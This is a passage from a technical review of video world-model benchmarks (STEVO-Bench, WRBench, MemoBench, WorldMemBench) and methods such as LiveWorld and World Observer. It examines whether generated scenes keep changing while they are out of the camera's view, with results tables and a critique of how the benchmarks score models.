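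|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6% | 17.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4% | 13.1% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| WAN 2.2 | 46.2% | 7.7% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| Genie 3 | 84.7% | 2.9% | 27.3% | 0% |
| LingBot-World | 35.6% | 3.4% | 76.3% | 0% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 55.4% | 0% | 88.2% | 0% |
| GEN3C | 90.6% | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |

The last four models are camera-controlled. They almost never advance a process while the camera is pointed away from it, although three of them keep the scene coherent more often than the general models do.

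Some low progress scores may reflect a failure to hide the object, because the percentages appear to be shares of all videos. CogVideoX 1.5 hid the object in only about 50 of 225 tasks, and its success rate of 0.5% is too low to be a share of those tasks alone. But failure to hide the object can't explain most of Veo 3's failures. Veo 3 started the process in 88% of its videos and hid the object in 82%, so it did both in at least 70%. Even if all its progress came from those videos, the progress rate among them would be at most 25%.

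Ma and colleagues also ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro without the interruption. On average, the process progressed in 84.6% of videos when it stayed in full view and in 17.4% when the view was interrupted. Success fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. The models can therefore often generate the process when it is visible. In one example, an air mattress deflates normally in view but stops deflating when the lights go out. The averages for interrupted videos are higher than the table implies, so the comparison may cover only some of the tasks. The prompt for interrupted videos also asks for an additional event, so part of the drop may come from having to follow two instructions at once.

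The verifiers agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other, but neither agreement is strong for judgments of progress. On a measure that weights "yes" and "no" cases equally, where random answers would score 0.5, the verifier scored 0.64 against the annotators, and the annotators scored 0.62 against each other. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors in judgment are unlikely to explain a drop from 85% to 17%.

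### Memory that preserves the last view

Camera-controlled models had trouble generating camera movement and scene changes at the same time. When Genie 3 did generate a rocket launch, the camera tilted up to follow the rocket instead of turning right as instructed. Ma and colleagues suggest that the training data is responsible. Developers often teach camera control with renderings of static 3D scenes, and a model could learn from these that the world stands still whenever the camera moves.

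Ma and colleagues also tested VMem, a model with a memory module that retrieves earlier views. It could reproduce the opening frame quite accurately after the camera turned away, but the process had not advanced. They conclude that memory modules strengthen the bias towards frozen scenes, because they make a model more likely to reproduce an object's old appearance. The evidence for this is limited, because they did not compare VMem with a version that lacked the memory, and its videos had such severe visual faults that they judged them only by eye. The example does show that a model can reproduce an earlier view well without updating it.

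### WRBench and MemoBench

A single score can combine several kinds of failure. Suppose a generated video is supposed to have a cat jump onto a bed while the camera looks away. The camera may never turn, the cat may not come back into view, or it may come back still on the floor. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench to separate these cases. Of the 9,600 videos generated with 23 models, only 2,073 hid the target and then showed it again clearly enough to judge.

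For those videos, a vision-language model answered questions about whether the target was in the right state. The score is the average probability it gave to the favourable answers, so 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the videos were correct. These are some of the results:

| Model | Videos with a judgeable return | State while visible | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
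| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Hunyuan WorldPlay | 20.8% | 0.523 | 0.603 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |

The target returns to view most often in videos from models given a source video or a stored 3D record of the scene, but these models don't clearly score higher on the target's state when it returns. Hailuo, which is given only a text request for the camera movement, has one of the best scores for visible state, but the target rarely leaves the frame in its videos.

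Lu and colleagues conclude that when a target returns to view, models resume it in the state it was in when it left. The scores alone don't establish this, because 14 of the 23 models score higher when the target returns than while it is visible. The two sets of scores cover different sets of videos, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show no sign of a general drop caused by looking away. STEVO-Bench's comparison with uninterrupted videos is better evidence of such a drop.

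WRBench provides clearer evidence about which changes are difficult because its events vary independently in whether the target moves and whether it changes in place, for example by folding or tipping over. Adding a change in place lowered the score for the target's state when the camera returned by 0.068 on average, while adding a move raised it by 0.038. Gen3C scored 0.711 when the target only moved and 0.559 when it changed in place. A stored 3D record of where surfaces were can't include a fold that happened after the camera turned away.

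Making a model larger did not improve its state score. Between the 1.3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of one Wan model, the share of videos with a judgeable return rose from 13.8% to 18.2%, while the state score fell from 0.657 to 0.621. These scores are based on only about 70 and 90 videos, respectively, so the fall is weak evidence that increasing a model's size lowers its score.

*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models using 360 reference videos that show what should happen, 196 rendered in a game engine and 164 filmed. The Object Reappearance Score is a detector's average confidence that it has found the target in the frames after the target's return, with a miss counted as zero. The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.582. The score measures whether a recognisable object came back, so a candle that had stopped burning could score as well as one that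 had burned down.

Chen and colleagues checked the object's identity, path and state by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions. HunyuanWorldPlay passed 55.6% of the questions about memory. LTX-Video passed 57.0%, but it barely moved the camera, so the object often never left the frame.

MemoBench and WRBench both find that a still camera can make a model look consistent, and that a model can produce attractive frames and control the camera accurately but get the scene wrong when the camera returns to it. In WRBench, HyDRA had the most accurate camera movement but the lowest score for the state of the scene when the camera returned. STEVO-Bench and WRBench both find that a model can recall a scene's layout well but fail to change what is in it.

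### The newest interactive models

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine interactive models, including Matrix-Game 3.5 and LingBot-World, on 260 cases. In 200 of them, people, objects and surroundings should look the same each time the camera returns. In the other 60, an event should progress while it is out of view.

HY-WorldPlay led on all seven measures of static memory but started only 19 of the 60 prescribed events (31.7%). It also had the best reappearance score in MemoBench and the highest coherence in STEVO-Bench, where its progress score was zero. Results from all three benchmarks, which use different scenes and scoring methods, thus suggest that the model retains scenes well but changes them little. Zhou and colleagues score starting an event separately from continuing it, because failing to start an event is not a failure of memory.

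They also sent the camera away several times and compared each return with the same opening view. Quality declined from one return to the next, even when the camera returned to the right position. When the second departure was vertical instead of horizontal, one measure of the surroundings fell by a further 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test with a single return would not reveal either effect. Quality possibly declines because these models generate new frames from their own earlier frames, so an error in the first return can become part of the input for the second.

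### Judging where an object went

All four benchmarks rely at least partly on a model that judges how the returned scene looks. *World Observer* argues that such a judge cannot verify where an object went. When a car and the camera are both moving, the car's true path depends on its distance and on how the camera turned, and vision-language models estimate both poorly. In one example, a judge rated an object's motion as consistent even though the object had stopped while out of view. In another, it accepted a car whose new path did not follow from its old one.

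Two examples are too few to show how often judges make such mistakes. But the benchmarks' comparisons with human ratings don't fully answer the objection, because people watching the same frames may also misjudge how far an object travelled.

The alternative in *World Observer* is to measure displacement. A segmentation model finds the object in the last frame before it leaves and the first frame after it returns, and a depth model places it in 3D. Let $d$ be the displacement between those two positions and $d^*$ the displacement expected over the same interval. The object's score is

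$$\max\left(0,\frac{d\cdot d^*}{\max(\lVert d\rVert,\lVert d^*\rVert)^2}\right)$$

If a car should have moved 10 metres, it scores 1 for moving 10 metres in the right direction, 0.5 for moving 20 and 0.2 for moving 2. It scores 0 for standing still or reversing. One version of the measure takes the expected displacement, $d^*$, from a real or simulated reference video, and another extrapolates it from the object's motion before it left view. Because displacement is undefined for objects that don't leave and return as they should, a third number gives the share that do.

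This answers the objection for moving objects, subject to errors in segmentation and depth. It can't check whether ice melted or a shirt was folded, because those changes can happen without the object moving. The version based on earlier motion would also penalise a car that correctly stopped at a red light.

### Advancing unseen entities separately

Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorld*, tried to fix frozen scenes by separating what happens in the world from how the camera shows it. Their system works in rounds:

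1. It builds a 3D point cloud of the static background from the frames generated so far.
2. A detector looks for people, animals and other moving things. For each new one, the system sets up a "monitor", a virtual camera fixed at the place from which the main camera saw it.
3. A video model generates what happens in front of each monitor, following a text script, even when the main camera points elsewhere.
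4. The system places the moving figures from these videos into the 3D scene and projects everything onto the main camera's view. A renderer, built on the same video model, turns the projection into finished frames.

A dog that was eating when the main camera turned away therefore keeps eating in its monitor's video. FloWM, the model with a shifting memory map, also updates unseen objects, but its updates suit simple motion. LiveWorld can generate more complex changes, such as an animal finishing a meal.

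Duan and colleagues tested LiveWorld on their own benchmark of 100 scenes, using a vision-language model to check whether the scripted events had happened. LiveWorld scored 59.1% at the first return to the original viewpoint and 54.6% at the second, compared with 20.1% and 14.7% for the best of three other models. Without the monitors' updates, it scored 18.5% and 14.0%, although its backgrounds stayed about as accurate. The improvement therefore comes from updating the moving figures. Because the script specifies what the figures do, the test measures whether the system can carry out an unseen event and show the result, not whether it can predict what would happen.

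The gain did not carry over to WRBench, where LiveWorld scored 0.600 for state on return, lower than several models without monitors. Lu and colleagues report that LiveWorld sometimes duplicated a target when it came back into view. LiveWorld also runs at most three monitors at once, and events in different monitors cannot affect each other.

### Generating a panorama alongside the agent's view

World Observer keeps unseen regions changing by generating them as video. A single diffusion transformer generates the agent's ordinary view (the actor stream) together with a lower-resolution 360-degree panorama (the observer stream). A car that leaves the agent's view keeps moving in the panorama, and when the agent turns back, the model can use the part of the panorama that shows the car at that moment.

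The system warps both streams from the same initial panorama so that their geometry matches. Four sharp still images from that panorama supply detail that the low-resolution observer lacks. Observers can also be located away from the actor, for instance behind a building that blocks the actor's view.

The clearest evidence comes from removing components and testing on 100 simulated driving scenes. The last column is the product of the first two, which is roughly equivalent to giving a zero to every object that failed to leave and return.

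| Version | Objects that leave and return | Displacement score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observer | 0.674 | 0.387 | 0.26 |
| One observer | 0.580 | 0.531 | 0.31 |
| Two observers | 0.722 | 0.528 | 0.38 |

With one observer, returning objects moved more accurately, but fewer objects returned, so the displacement score overstates the overall gain. The version with two observers also starts with a second panorama, which gives it more information about the scene. In all these tests, a text prompt describes the objects' motion, and the videos last only 77 frames, which the model processes together. The tests show whether motion continues out of view, but not whether the model retains it for long.

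The method needs a starting panorama, which an agent with one forward-facing camera doesn't have. It also generates the region behind the agent at every step, which makes the problem easier because the model doesn't have to store information about an object there without depicting it.

### From the video back to the latent

If a scene returns correctly, the system must have kept the necessary information somewhere, unless the model could have guessed it. In these benchmarks, the model often can guess. When the prompt says that a cat jumps onto the bed, a model can show a cat on the bed without retaining anything from the video. A stricter test would check a detail that varies between videos and is not in the prompt, such as the colour of the cat's collar.

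Even then, the information does not have to be in a latent carried from step to step, because of the history bypass that Gao and colleagues describe. LiveWorld stores it in point clouds and monitor videos, World Observer in a panorama, and many other models in saved frames.

An incorrect return is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the information, kept it without using it, advanced the process wrongly, or rendered the right state badly. Zhou and colleagues held one model fixed and changed only which earlier frames it could use. The model did better on most memory measures with recent frames plus those relevant to the current view than with the full history. The full history included all of those frames, so missing information can't explain the worse results. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) describes a similar finding from a study called WorldTrace, in which old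 content remained in the model's cache but the model could no longer retrieve it. In V-JEPA 2, a trace of a hidden ball also remained after the model had stopped predicting that the ball was there.

Experimenters can narrow down why a model fails by comparing its results on matched videos. In the first, the camera looks away from a static scene and back, so a failure cannot come from mispredicting change. In the second, a changing process stays in full view, so a failure cannot come from forgetting unseen things. In the third, the camera looks away while the process continues. Experimenters can attribute the failure to carrying a changing state through the gap only if the model passes the first two tests and fails the third. Finding where in the model the failure occurs requires access to its internals.

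Scoring each video against one expected outcome is also a poor test of how a model represents uncertainty. If a pedestrian could turn left or right while out of view, a model with the correct belief will often generate the turn that did not happen in the reference video. To test that belief from outputs, an experimenter would have to generate many videos from the same history and compare each turn's frequency with its true probability.
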